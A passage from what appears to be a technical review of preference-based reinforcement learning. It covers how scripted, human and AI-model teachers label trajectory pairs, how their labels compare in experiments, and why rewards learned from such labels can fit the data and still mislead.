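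The program first checks whether the better clip's total is below a "skip" threshold. If so, it discards the pair, as a person might if neither clip showed anything worth judging. It would discard A and B with a threshold of 7 but continue with a threshold of 5.

Next, the program compares the difference between the totals with an "equal" threshold. With a threshold of 3, the difference of 2 is too small to pick a winner, so the label is (0.5, 0.5). With a threshold of 1, the program goes on to choose a winner.

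The program chooses between clips A and B at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, after two adjustments. One multiplies the difference between the clips' totals by a rationality constant, β. With β = 0 the program is equally likely to choose either clip, with β = 0.5 it chooses A 73 per cent of the time, and with β = 1 it does so 88 per cent of the time. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing A approaches 100 per cent. The other adjustment represents short-sightedness by multiplying each reward by γ once for every step that remains in the clip, so early steps count for less, the reverse of discounting in a return. With γ = 0.5, A's total falls to 2 and B's to 3.5, so the program is more likely to choose B.

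The last lines add mistakes. With a probability of ε, the program reverses its choice, however clear the difference was.

Lee and colleagues test six teachers, each with at most one fault. The table shows how each would label A and B, using the illustrative thresholds and γ from above.

| Teacher | Fault | Label for A (total 6) and B (total 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A is better |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | A is better 88 per cent of the time |
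| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A is better 90 per cent of the time |
| Skip | Threshold of 7 | No label |
| Equal | Threshold of 3 | Equal |
| Myopic | γ = 0.5 | B is better |

The Stochastic and Mistake teachers look alike here but differ on easier pairs. If the totals were 60 and 40, the Stochastic teacher would almost never choose the worse clip, while the Mistake teacher would still choose it one time in ten. Lee and colleagues use γ = 0.9 for the Myopic teacher, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65 per cent of the weight.

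Because rewards have different scales in different tasks, the benchmark adjusts its thresholds to the agent's performance:

threshold = 0.1 × average return × (clip length ÷ episode length)

The threshold is a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip. For a cart-pole policy that scores 500 points in 500 steps, the threshold for a 50-step clip would be 5 points.

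Scripted teachers handle ties in different ways. *B-Pref* gives a simple rule for the perfect teacher in which the first clip wins only if its total is higher, so the second clip wins every tie. The full algorithm with no faults should describe the same teacher, but it settles ties at random because its formula gives each clip a 50 per cent chance whatever the value of β. The oracle that Christiano and colleagues used reports tied clips as equal. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) leaves out pairs whose rewards differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the returns.

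If the order of the clips is random, the second-clip rule and the coin toss both favour each behaviour about half the time. But if the newer clip always came second, the rule would consistently favour newer behaviour for reasons unrelated to the task.

### Noise around the same reward

The B-Pref algorithm uses no information about the clips except the written reward. If two clips earn the same reward at every step, the algorithm can't distinguish them, and collecting more labels doesn't help. The reward model may still give them slightly different totals, by chance or because of what it learned from other pairs, but that difference doesn't reflect a preference by the teacher.

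In one 50-step clip of cart-pole, which lasts one second, the cart stays almost still at the centre. In another clip of the same length, it drifts 20 centimetres to the right. The pole stays up in both, so each clip gets 50 points under Gymnasium's reward. The Equal teacher labels the clips as equal. The Oracle, Stochastic, Mistake and Myopic teachers in effect choose between them at random, as does the Skip teacher, because 50 points is far above its threshold. None of the teachers consistently favours the clip where the cart stays still, even if that is what the designer wants.

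The standard cart-pole reward is unsuitable for a scripted teacher. Since the last step of a failed episode also earns a point, every 50-step clip earns 50 points. Lee and colleagues compare only clips of the same length, so every pair would tie. A researcher would have to change the task, for example by letting the simulation continue after a fall and giving no points while the pole is down. The *B-Pref* tasks, which involve two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, avoid this problem because their rewards vary from step to step.

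With the distance penalty of 0.1 points per metre, the teacher can distinguish the carts, because the drifting cart averages 10 centimetres from the centre during its clip and loses half a point. The Oracle now always chooses the parked cart, but the Stochastic teacher chooses it only 62 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 5 points, the Equal teacher still calls the clips equal, and would do so until the drifting cart averaged a metre from the centre. The teacher's settings can therefore hide differences in reward, but they can't add information that the reward lacks.

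Short-sightedness only partly fits the description of these faults as noise, because it changes the standard of judgment and reverses the choice between clips A and B every time. But the new standard is still a weighted sum of the same rewards, so two clips with identical rewards at every step remain tied.

A person might do better with the two carts, depending on the instructions. Christiano and colleagues gave their paid judges a written guide. In the pendulum task, their version of cart-pole, they told judges to look for a pendulum that points approximately up. The guide mentions the cart's position only indirectly, by noting that the pendulum may be off the screen. A judge who followed this strictly would call the two clips a tie. For the double pendulum, they also told judges that the cart should be near the centre, so the same judge would choose the parked cart.

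Some of the guide's rules are nearly formulas. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, being close for part of the clip and far away for the rest is worse than being at an intermediate distance throughout. A penalty on squared distance gives the same ranking, because an arm that spends half the clip at 0 centimetres and half at 10 has an average penalty of 50, while one that stays at 5 centimetres has an average of 25. People who follow such a guide are carrying out part of a script themselves. But they are also told to choose the clip "in which better things happen", which lets them reject behaviour that nobody had thought to mention.

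### When the script has information that people lack

A scripted teacher can also base its labels on things that a person can't see. In OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, the rewards for simulated robots include a penalty for large joint torques, the turning forces that the motors apply. A viewer can't see torque in a video, so two clips may look equally good to a person while the script ranks one above the other. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because they didn't reflect what a person would prefer from watching the clips. This made the scripted and human judgments easier to compare, but it also meant that a robot that strains its motors could earn as much reward as one that moves the same way with less force.

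They removed early episode endings for a different reason. An ending gives the agent information about the task even if the reward model has learned nothing. Suppose the model gives +0.1 for every step of standard cart-pole. An agent that balances the pole for 500 steps earns 50 and one that drops it after 10 steps earns 1, so the agent can learn to balance without the labels. If the model gave −0.1 instead, the agent would earn more by dropping the pole quickly. Comparisons between equally long clips can't determine which constant is right, so an experiment might succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the feedback.

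Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn from the labels. In the Atari games, they also stopped telling the agent when it lost a life and covered the on-screen score, because a network could have learned to read its reward there.

Even without such leaks, a script can detect differences too fine for people to judge. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that twice fails to press a button, once moving a long way upwards and once moving a short way back and to the left. A person could compare the distance to the button or the smoothness of the movement, but would find it hard to decide which attempt was better overall. The scripted teacher adds up the rewards and gives a definite answer. Pairs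 like this are common early in training, when nearly every clip shows a failure, so scripted labels are probably least like human ones then.

Tu and colleagues argue that relying on a predefined reward undermines the purpose of preference learning, and *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of training unrealistic. Both criticisms are fair if the aim is to train a robot for a task with no written reward, but they are weaker if the aim is to compare two learning algorithms.

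### Teachers with other rules

Some scripts use individual features of the behaviour. The script in *PREDILECT* (2024) compares total rewards, with a 10 per cent error rate, and also highlights a feature when it passes a threshold. The feature is forward speed for the Half-Cheetah and the distance between fingers and goal for Reacher. A similar rule for cart-pole could choose the clip in which the pole leans less. It would distinguish a pole at 1 degree from one at 10 degrees, which earn the same standard reward, but not a parked cart from a drifting one if both held the pole equally upright. A rule that used only the distance from the centre would distinguish those two carts, but it would also rank a parked cart with a fallen pole above a drifting cart with an upright one.

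Another approach compares the agent with a policy that already performs the task. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) does this on cart-pole, basing its feedback on the difference between the agent's action and the reference policy's. Metz and colleagues likewise use trained experts to generate demonstrations and corrections, two of their six types of simulated feedback. This kind of teacher can distinguish the two carts because the reference policy itself either parks or drifts. But if the reference policy learned from the standard reward, that reward did not determine whether it parks or drifts, so the next agent is trained to match an accidental result of an earlier training run.

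Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, simulate 30 users with different tastes. The program scores each clip from 0 to 1 on three features. For the Hopper and the Walker, these are energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait. Each user has three weights that add up to 1, and calls a clip good if its weighted score is above 0.5. Suppose a Hopper clip scores 0.9 for efficiency, 0.3 for posture and 0.4 for gait:

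| User's weights (efficiency, posture, gait) | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.73 | Good |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.42 | Bad |

The two users disagree without either making a mistake, which no setting of a single B-Pref teacher can represent. This helps Kim and colleagues study how to serve many people with a few policies. But all 30 users judge the same three features. If a strange gait scored the same as a normal one on all three, each user would label the two gaits the same way.

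Kim and colleagues also add the five B-Pref faults, adapted to single clips, but the same setting can have a very different effect here. The stochastic fault now depends on how far a clip's score is from 0.5. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so this distance can't exceed 0.5, and with β = 1 even a perfect clip is labelled "good" only 62 per cent of the time. In *B-Pref*, where totals can differ by many points, the same β leaves clear cases almost free of error. Kim and colleagues apply one randomly chosen fault to each label and report that their two noise levels change 16 and 28 per cent of the labels. These percentages are easier to compare between studies than the settings are.

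### Language and vision models as judges

An AI model can judge trajectories without access to the written reward. Tu and colleagues converted each trajectory into a text list of coordinates and asked the language model GPT-4o-mini which of two came closer to the goal. It agreed with the scripted teacher on 58.2 per cent of pairs, not far above chance. Asking about each pair in both orders and discarding inconsistent answers raised agreement to 64.8 per cent. Agreement reached 72.3 per cent when they also trained the reward model on improved trajectories generated by the language model, partly because the resulting policy was better and its behaviour was easier to judge.

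The scripted teacher's answers count as correct in these figures. If the language model preferred a smoother movement and the written reward ignored smoothness, that preference would count as an error. The figures can't distinguish poor judgment from a reasonable difference in preference, although with many pairs of failed attempts, poor judgment is more likely.

Wu and colleagues found that when a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, compared two clips, it tended to favour the second and sometimes attributed details of one clip to the other. They had it describe each clip separately before comparing them, and allowed it to abstain. It often abstained when clips looked alike, so they trained a second program to predict which pairs the model could judge and asked mostly about those. This reduces the number of questions needed, but it also makes the system less likely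 to ask about two clips that differ only in a slow drift. Across six simulated robot-arm tasks, policies trained this way succeeded 88 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for RL-VLM-F, an earlier method with a similar judge.

*Robometer* (2026) notes that RL-VLM-F compares only the final frame of each trajectory. A single frame can't show speed, so even a perfect judge couldn't tell a drifting cart from a parked one in the same place. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 pairs of images per task. The best, Gemini-2.0-Flash, was right more than 70 per cent of the time on every task. These are older or smaller models, so the results are a poor guide to what the best current ones can do.

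Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, limit the damage from wrong labels. They keep a simple reward for completing the task and use the labels only to learn a shaping bonus that cancels out over an episode. Bad labels can therefore slow learning but can't change which policy is optimal. The method still requires someone to write a rule that recognises success.

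Written instructions can make an AI judge behave much like a scripted teacher. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, ask a language model to compare four-legged robots separately on speed, stability and smoothness. The stability instructions ask for a steady body height and little rolling or pitching, and the smoothness instructions penalise stumbles and abrupt changes of action. The researchers set the weights by hand, giving smoothness 0.1 on flat ground and 0.25 on stairs, compared with 1.5 for speed. The policies did at least as well as ones trained on an expert's formula, but success was measured by how accurately the robot followed commanded speeds and turns, so an odd gait that followed them well would have scored just as highly.

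An AI judge might still prefer the parked cart without being told to because, unlike a scripted teacher, it has learned from human descriptions and pictures of what balancing normally looks like. But a designer can't read an AI judge's preferences in advance, as they can a script's rule, and has to discover them by testing. The format of the question also matters. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to rank finished policies from videos, requires the model to pick one video from each pair, so one policy wins even when the two are equally good.

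### Comparing algorithms

Scripted teachers are most useful for testing how well an algorithm recovers a known reward from a limited number of labels. In these tests, the reward doesn't have to describe good walking, as long as every algorithm has the same target. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* uses scripted feedback to exclude human inconsistency and limited attention, which would make a comparison between methods less fair. *POLAR* (2022), a set of robotics software tools, provides simulated feedback with adjustable noise so researchers can compare settings.

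*B-Pref* reports that, on a four-legged walking task, asking about the pairs on which the reward model was least certain worked better than choosing pairs at random, even though the Equal teacher called more of those pairs equal. On the same task, the Equal and Skip teachers led to better policies than the Oracle, which suggests that a forced choice between similar clips can be worse than no choice. The Stochastic and Mistake teachers often led to poor policies under both algorithms tested. These effects would have been very hard to isolate with human judges, whose faults occur together and vary from day to day.

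*B-Pref* scores agents only by the written reward. In its Walker walking task, an agent that learned the one-legged gait from scripted labels would get a perfect score if it earned the maximum return.

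## How scripted labels and human labels compare in experiments

A scripted teacher can replace human labelers only if its labels lead to similar policies. Several studies have tested this by training agents on each kind of label. Nearly all judge the agents by their return under the task's written reward, which the scripted teacher also uses to choose between clips.

### Seven hundred human comparisons

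Christiano and colleagues compared human and scripted labels on eight simulated robot tasks. For each task, one agent learned from 700 human comparisons. Other agents learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons by a scripted teacher, and others trained directly on the written reward.

Agents trained with 700 labels performed almost as well as agents trained on the reward itself. Human labels were usually slightly less useful than scripted ones, ranging from half as useful to equally useful depending on the task. Agents trained with 1,400 scripted labels did slightly better than agents trained on the reward, perhaps because a learned reward also gives points for behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent gets useful signals earlier.

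With a single human run per task, a small difference could easily be due to chance. The labellers also differed between tasks. Contractors who didn't know the algorithm judged most tasks, but one of the researchers judged Reacher and Half-Cheetah to save time. A contractor on the Hopper task departed from the usual schedule, which made that agent's progress uneven.

The Ant task, in which a four-legged robot has to move to the right, was an exception, because the agent trained on human labels did much better than those trained on scripted labels. The contractors had instructions to put standing upright first, and to compare speeds only if both robots were upright or neither was. The written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but this bonus was added to the other terms, so a robot could make up for losing it by moving fast enough.

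Human labels led to better performance than scripted labels here, even on the measure the scripted teacher used, which makes the result more convincing. But the advantage may have come from the instructions given to the human labelers. A program could apply the same rule by first checking which robots are upright and then comparing their speeds, but Christiano and colleagues didn't test such a program.

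The Atari racing game Enduro gives better evidence that the human labellers themselves helped. Their instructions said only to overtake other cars and avoid being overtaken, but they also tended to reward progress towards overtaking. This extra credit helped because an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes anything, and the agent trained on their labels beat one trained on the game's score. In most of the other games, 5,500 human labels did as well as 5,500 scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 scripted labels. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

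### A backflip with and without a formula

The researchers also taught the Hopper to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward. They gave about 900 judgements themselves in under an hour, while the agent built up about 70 hours of simulated experience. For comparison, OpenAI spent two hours writing this reward function:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × drive + 0.05 × backslide)

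| Term | What it measures | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| backroll | How fast the torso is turning backwards | Multiplies everything in the brackets; negative if the torso turns forwards |
| height | How high the torso is | Adds 30 per cent per metre |
| drive (`vel_act` in the code) | Each motor's command times the speed of its joint, summed over three joints | Adds reward when the motors push the joints the way they are already moving |
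| backslide | How fast the robot is travelling backwards | Adds 5 per cent per metre per second |

A Hopper that jumps without turning gets no reward, because backroll multiplies the whole bracket. Over an episode, the first part of the reward is proportional to the total angle the torso turns backwards. The other terms add reward for turning while high up, for travelling backwards and for driving the joints hard, which the standard Hopper reward penalises.

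The formula has no term for leaving the ground, completing a turn, landing on the foot or standing up between flips. Landing affects the reward only indirectly, because a Hopper that lands badly will probably struggle to turn again. Other things being equal, a Hopper that could roll backwards along the floor with its torso at 0.2 metres would receive only about 22 per cent less reward per turn than one with its torso at 1.2 metres.

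The policy trained on human judgements did a backflip, landed upright and repeated it. The policy trained on the formula also did a backflip, but OpenAI calls it "a lot less elegant". That is the opinion of the people who supplied the labels, and it isn't based on any measurement. Another hour spent adding a term for landing to the formula might have narrowed the difference. Still, they compared the flips by eye rather than with the formula, which would presumably have favoured the policy trained on it.

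A formula that scores each moment separately cannot capture some behaviours. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a Hopper that learned from 300 human comparisons to do two backflips in a single jump. Its reward model took into account earlier events in the clip. A model that scored each moment separately failed to teach the double flip. OpenAI's formula has the same limitation, because a single observation includes how fast the torso is turning but not how many turns it has completed.

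### Fifty judges for every pair

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) collected far more human labels. They used the DeepMind Control Suite's Walker, with separate tasks for standing, walking and running. In each of ten rounds, they chose 200 pairs of clips and showed each pair to 50 people, who could pick a clip, call the two equal or say they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label, and they used 100 of the labelled pairs for training. Altogether, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 judgements.

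For each task, one agent learned from these labels, another from scripted labels and a third directly from the written reward. As in *B-Pref*, an agent's score is its return divided by the reward-trained agent's return, here with both measured at the same stage of training.

| Task | Human, after first round | Scripted, after first round | Human, after last round | Scripted, after last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
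| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The first round is the cleanest comparison, because the agents had only explored without a task and both teachers judged the same clips. The human labels did better on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties, since people often called two clips of nearly random movement equal, while the script always preferred one. This fits the finding in *B-Pref* that letting a teacher call close pairs equal sometimes produces better policies. However, the agents had completed only about 30,000 of their 500,000 training steps. The reward-trained agent had probably learned little by then, especially about running, so a score of 1.01 is a modest result.

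The agents trained on human labels and those trained on scripted labels then performed about equally well until the last round of labels, at step 190,000. After that, the agents trained on scripted labels did better, especially at standing.

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people can no longer guide a policy well once its behaviour resembles the target. Their own figures complicate this explanation, because agreement among the judges rose over time, and it should have fallen if they had found it increasingly hard to tell good clips from bad. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last.

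In the later rounds, the judges agreed with one another most often on the standing task. But their labels matched the script's least often on that task, and the loss in score was largest there. The judges may have shared a preference that the written reward doesn't measure, or they may have shared a mistake. The learned reward may also have been wrong about postures that appeared in none of the clips. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

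In the paper's pictures of the Walker policy trained to walk from human labels, both feet are off the ground at once, which makes the gait a run. The policy trained to run may keep a foot on the ground, so Metcalf and colleagues say the two gaits may be swapped. The policy trained to walk still scored 0.80.

The judges may have correctly followed the guide they were given. Metcalf and colleagues took their walking instructions from Christiano and colleagues, whose guide for the Walker lists movement to the right as the first criterion and height as the tiebreaker. Running satisfies both, and neither the guide nor the score required a foot on the ground.

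### Ten labels, and two people with different tastes

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to train an agent with only ten labelled pairs of clips. Their method, VOTP, uses a video model to find unlabelled clips that resemble the labelled ones, then uses the known preferences to label thousands of other pairs. The agent learns entirely from recordings of earlier policies.

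VOTP was tested separately with scripted labels and human labels. For the Hopper and the Walker, the score is the return under the written reward, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. For the four robot-arm tasks, the score is the percentage of successful attempts. The last column comes from a separate test in which the reward was always zero.

| Recordings | Scripted labels | Human labels | Reward always zero |
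|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half from an expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walker, from a partly trained policy | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walker, half from an expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Open a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Open a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The plate and puck tasks have the same scripted result, 57.6 with a standard deviation of 5.4, which looks like a copying error. The paper's main results also give 57.6 for both, but with standard deviations of 5.4 and 7.4, so the error seems to affect only the standard deviation. The human results for these two tasks also share a standard deviation, 11.3, which may be another error.

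The Walker accounts for the whole difference between the averages. On the four arm tasks, which are scored by success rather than reward, scripted labels averaged 67.6 and human labels 67.2.

The comparison leaves out one set of Hopper recordings, because Luu and colleagues found scripted labels ineffective on it even in large numbers and used only human labels for it. *Preference Transformer* reports the opposite result on the same recordings. With an ordinary reward model, scripted labels led to a score of 62.8 and human labels to 11.6, although the human runs varied enormously. Whether scripted or human labels fail on these recordings seems to depend on the rest of the method.

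In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied teachers with different preferences. Two of the researchers each judged 200 pairs of Half-Cheetah clips in less than 30 minutes. One had instructions to prefer fast forward movement, and the other to prefer calm movement with little effort. The policy trained on the first person's labels took long, bounding strides, while the one trained on the second person's labels moved in a low crouch and covered less ground.

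The two people clearly taught different gaits, but two scripts might have done so too. In the main experiments, one scripted teacher weights speed at 0.6 and saving effort at 0.4, and the other reverses the weights. Adikari and colleagues don't compare the gaits those scripts produce with the human-trained ones. The second person's instructions didn't ask for a crouch. Perhaps that person liked it, or perhaps it was the first calm gait that training found. The researchers present the experiment only as a demonstration that the method works with real people.

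### One reward for both the labels and the score

In most of these experiments, the written reward both determines the scripted labels and grades the agents. This gives agents trained on scripted labels an advantage, because they are tested on the same criterion that produced their labels, whereas the human labelers may have used a different one.

In cart-pole, human labelers who want the cart parked might train an agent that parks it but drops the pole a few steps early. This agent would score lower than one that was trained on scripted labels and lets the cart drift, even if everyone who watches prefers the parked cart. If neither agent drops the pole, their scores tie, and the human labels seem to have added nothing.

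Something similar may have happened with the Walker in the VOTP experiment. The human labels came from *Preference Transformer*, whose own researchers did the labelling. They were instructed to mark down a Walker that slipped or used only one leg, even if it travelled further than the other one. The written reward increases with forward speed and has no such rule. A policy that gave up some speed for a normal gait would have followed the labels correctly but earned less of the written reward.

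The result on the half-expert Walker recordings fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. With a reward of zero, the learning algorithm roughly imitates the recordings, which gave a score of 100.7. Scripted labels raised the score to 108.1, while human labels lowered it to 90.8. The human labels led the policy away from high-scoring behaviour, either because people disliked something about that behaviour or because ten labels were too few to convey what they liked.

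*Preference Transformer* scores agents trained on human labels by the written reward, on the grounds that its labellers were experts in robotics and reinforcement learning. Expertise makes careless labels less likely, but these experts followed instructions that sometimes contradicted the reward. Christiano and colleagues are more careful. They use a numerical score where a known reward function could have generated the preferences, and otherwise propose describing the goal in words and judging the behaviour by eye.

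A human label that disagrees with the written reward isn't necessarily an error, though some researchers treat every such disagreement as one. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examines human labels for a simulated hand that manipulates a pen. On two sets of recordings, 60 and 55 per cent of the labels contradicted the reward, and the paper calls the labels exceptionally noisy. Random labels would contradict the reward about half the time, so with only about 100 labels per set, these figures suggest that the labels had little to do with the reward. They don't show that the labels were random, because people may have consistently preferred something the reward didn't measure.

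The paper supports its conclusion with an experiment on a four-legged robot. Randomly reversing scripted labels harmed training, especially as the share of reversed labels approached half. This shows the effect of random errors, but a consistent preference for another kind of movement could train a perfectly good policy that still scores badly.

A high score also doesn't show that the agent does what people wanted. The "walk" that was actually a run scored 0.80, and the Walker in *PEBBLE* that walked on one leg reached the maximum score.

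### The case for the scripts

The comparisons still have some value despite the circular scoring. In the first round of the Metcalf study, human and scripted labels matched on 71 per cent of pairs for standing, 75 per cent for walking and 58 per cent for running. These figures understate the agreement, because the script never labelled a pair as a tie, so every human tie counted as a mismatch. Training can also tolerate considerable disagreement. Running, for example, had the lowest match rate in that round but also the smallest difference in score between the two kinds of label.

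*Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting feedback from many people, reports that crowd-sourced labels were competitive with scripted ones in most environments. The results on the arm tasks in the VOTP study support the same conclusion and are harder to criticize as circular, because a person and a program can easily agree on whether a door is open.

People also make mistakes, especially when two clips look alike, and the gripper case shows that a camera angle can fool them consistently. Scripted labels avoid these errors, so they work better for training wherever the scripted reward describes the task well.

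The written reward for standing is probably close to what people mean by standing, since it mostly measures whether the torso is high and upright. A Walker that earns only 61 per cent as much as the reward-trained agent is probably crouching, leaning or falling over some of the time. The 50 people who judged each pair probably didn't want this, even though they increasingly agreed with one another. For walking and running, where style matters more, a lower score is weaker evidence of a worse policy.

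Researchers mainly use scripted teachers to compare algorithms, and for that purpose human and scripted labels don't have to produce the same policies. It would be enough if the same algorithm came out on top with both. *Preference Transformer* tested three kinds of reward model on the Hopper and the Walker, and the order changed:

| Reward model | Average score, scripted labels | Average score, human labels |
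|---|---|---|
| Scores each moment separately | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| Recurrent network with a memory of earlier moments | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| The paper's own model | 80.1 | 83.7 |

The recurrent network came first with scripted labels and the paper's own model with human ones. Results on the Hopper varied widely between runs, so the exact order isn't reliable. But the two older models did much worse with human labels, which a test with scripted labels alone would not have shown. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one method did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, while two others changed little. It concludes that the two kinds of label "should not be treated interchangeably".

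### Asking people to rank the finished policies

A blind comparison of the final policies would show whether human-trained agents lose points for doing what people wanted. For the standing task, researchers could film policies from several human-trained and script-trained runs and show viewers the videos in pairs, without revealing which labels had trained which policy. The viewers should not have supplied any of the labels, and they should be able to call a tie. If they preferred the human-trained policies despite the lower scores, the written reward would be a poor measure of the task. A preference for the script-trained policies would mean that training on human labels had produced a worse way of standing.

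*Preference Transformer* includes a small test of this kind. In 40 trials, evaluators compared anonymous recordings of a four-legged robot navigating a maze and preferred agents trained with the paper's own reward model. But all the agents had learned from human labels, so the test compared reward models rather than scripted and human labels. The evaluators were also the researchers who had supplied the labels.

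Researchers can also measure the features that people say they care about. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for an agent that must reach a goal among obstacles. People had said they preferred shorter, smoother paths that kept a safe distance from the obstacles. Adding a reward learned from their judgements to the task reward led to shorter paths on average and a higher success rate. Such measurements are easier to repeat than a ranking, but path length is itself a proxy. An agent could shorten its path by passing closer to an obstacle, so researchers also need to measure its distance from obstacles.

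The videos in a blind ranking should show whole episodes, because a slow drift like the creeping cart's is barely visible in a one-second clip. The viewers also need a description of the intended task, written before anyone sees the results. If they got the old Walker instructions, to prefer movement to the right and then height, they might well rank a run as the best walk. For that task, a record of when each foot touches the ground would be more reliable than any number of viewers.

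## Why a reward learned from feedback can fit the data and still mislead

Two policies can score the same under one reward. Feedback leaves a similar ambiguity, because two different rewards can agree with every label the teacher gave. A designer who fits a reward model to those labels could get either reward, and the agent may behave well under one and badly under the other.

### Rewards that produce the same data

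*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions would have produced the same data, no matter how much is collected. Whether this matters depends on what the designer wants the reward for, which is usually to find the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if every reward that fits the data has the same best policy as the true reward. Otherwise, some reward that fits the data has a different best policy, and more data of the same kind can't rule it out.

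Many rewards do share a best policy. Doubling every reward changes nothing, and neither does potential shaping, which adds the bonus that cancels out over an episode:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here R is the original reward for a step from state s to state s′, R′ is the shaped reward, and the potential Φ is zero wherever an episode ends.

Suppose a cart moves between four positions, A, B, C and D, and earns 8 points for reaching D, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.5, and the potentials are 0 for A, 4 for B, 6 for C and 0 for D.

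| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.5 × 6 − 4 = −1 | −1 |
| C to D | 8 | 0.5 × 0 − 6 = −6 | 2 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −4 |

A cart that goes straight from A to D has an original return of 0.25 × 8 = 2. Its shaped return is 2 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2, which is also 2. A cart that goes to B and back to A gains 2 and then loses 0.5 × 4 = 2, so rocking back and forth earns nothing. The two rewards differ greatly step by step but have the same best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, note that this remains true even if the environment responds differently to the agent's actions, as long as the states, actions and discount factor stay the same.

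### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Comparing short clips can distinguish these two rewards. Under the original reward, a one-step clip from A to B and another from B to C both earn nothing, so a teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry formula chooses each half the time. Under the shaped reward, the clips earn 2 and −1, and the teacher chooses the first 95 per cent of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between clips of every length determine the reward for every step that can happen in the environment. Comparisons of whole episodes reveal less. They can't reveal shaping if the potential is the same in every starting state, and they contain no information about steps the agent can never reach, but neither gap affects the best policy.

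The result for clips requires comparisons between clips of different lengths, including between a single step and an empty clip. Most experiments compare clips of equal length. These comparisons can't determine the constant part of the reward, so Christiano and colleagues shift their learned rewards to average zero.

The result also requires the teacher to make mistakes. Suppose that in each episode the agent makes a single choice between 1 point for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 3 points or nothing. The gamble is better, since it earns 1.5 points on average. If the teacher never errs, its labels show only that 3 points are better than 1 and 1 is better than nothing. A learned reward of 0, 2 and 3 for the three outcomes fits those labels perfectly, but it makes the certain option look better. A Bradley-Terry teacher would choose the best outcome over the middle one 88 per cent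 of the time if they were worth 3 and 1, and 73 per cent if they were worth 3 and 2, so with enough repeated comparisons the learner can estimate the gap from the teacher's error rate.

With unlimited data, the Stochastic teacher in *B-Pref* can provide more information than the Oracle, but this advantage depends on the teacher's errors following the formula exactly and on the teacher judging each pair many times.

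Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in a fixed environment, most kinds of feedback contain enough information to find the best policy, although error-free comparisons may not. This conclusion doesn't carry over to a changed environment, because a step that was impossible before had no influence on the labels, so its learned reward could be anything.

Gleave and colleagues give an example with three places, A, B and C. The user likes A best and C least, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent goes to A under either reward, so nobody notices the error until something blocks the way to A and the agent goes to C instead of B. Unlimited comparisons would expose the mistake, because some of them would compare B with C. But if the teacher sees only clips of an agent heading for A, the teacher never compares the two. Learning from demonstrations has the same problem, since, as Skalse and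 Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, people can do the same thing for different reasons.

### How missing labels lead to bad behaviour

In practice, a learned reward misleads mostly because the data are limited. Suppose a teacher wants a cart-pole agent to keep the pole upright, and the agent's early policy nearly always lets it fall to the right. Episodes continue after a fall, so the agent has to learn from the teacher's labels that falling is bad. In every recorded clip, the pole is either upright or leaning right.

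Two reward models fit these clips equally well. One subtracts a point for each degree of lean in either direction. The other does the same for lean to the right but adds a point for each degree to the left. The two models agree on the total for every recorded clip, so they predict the same answer to every comparison. On a clip where the pole leans 6 degrees to the left, they differ by 12 points per step.

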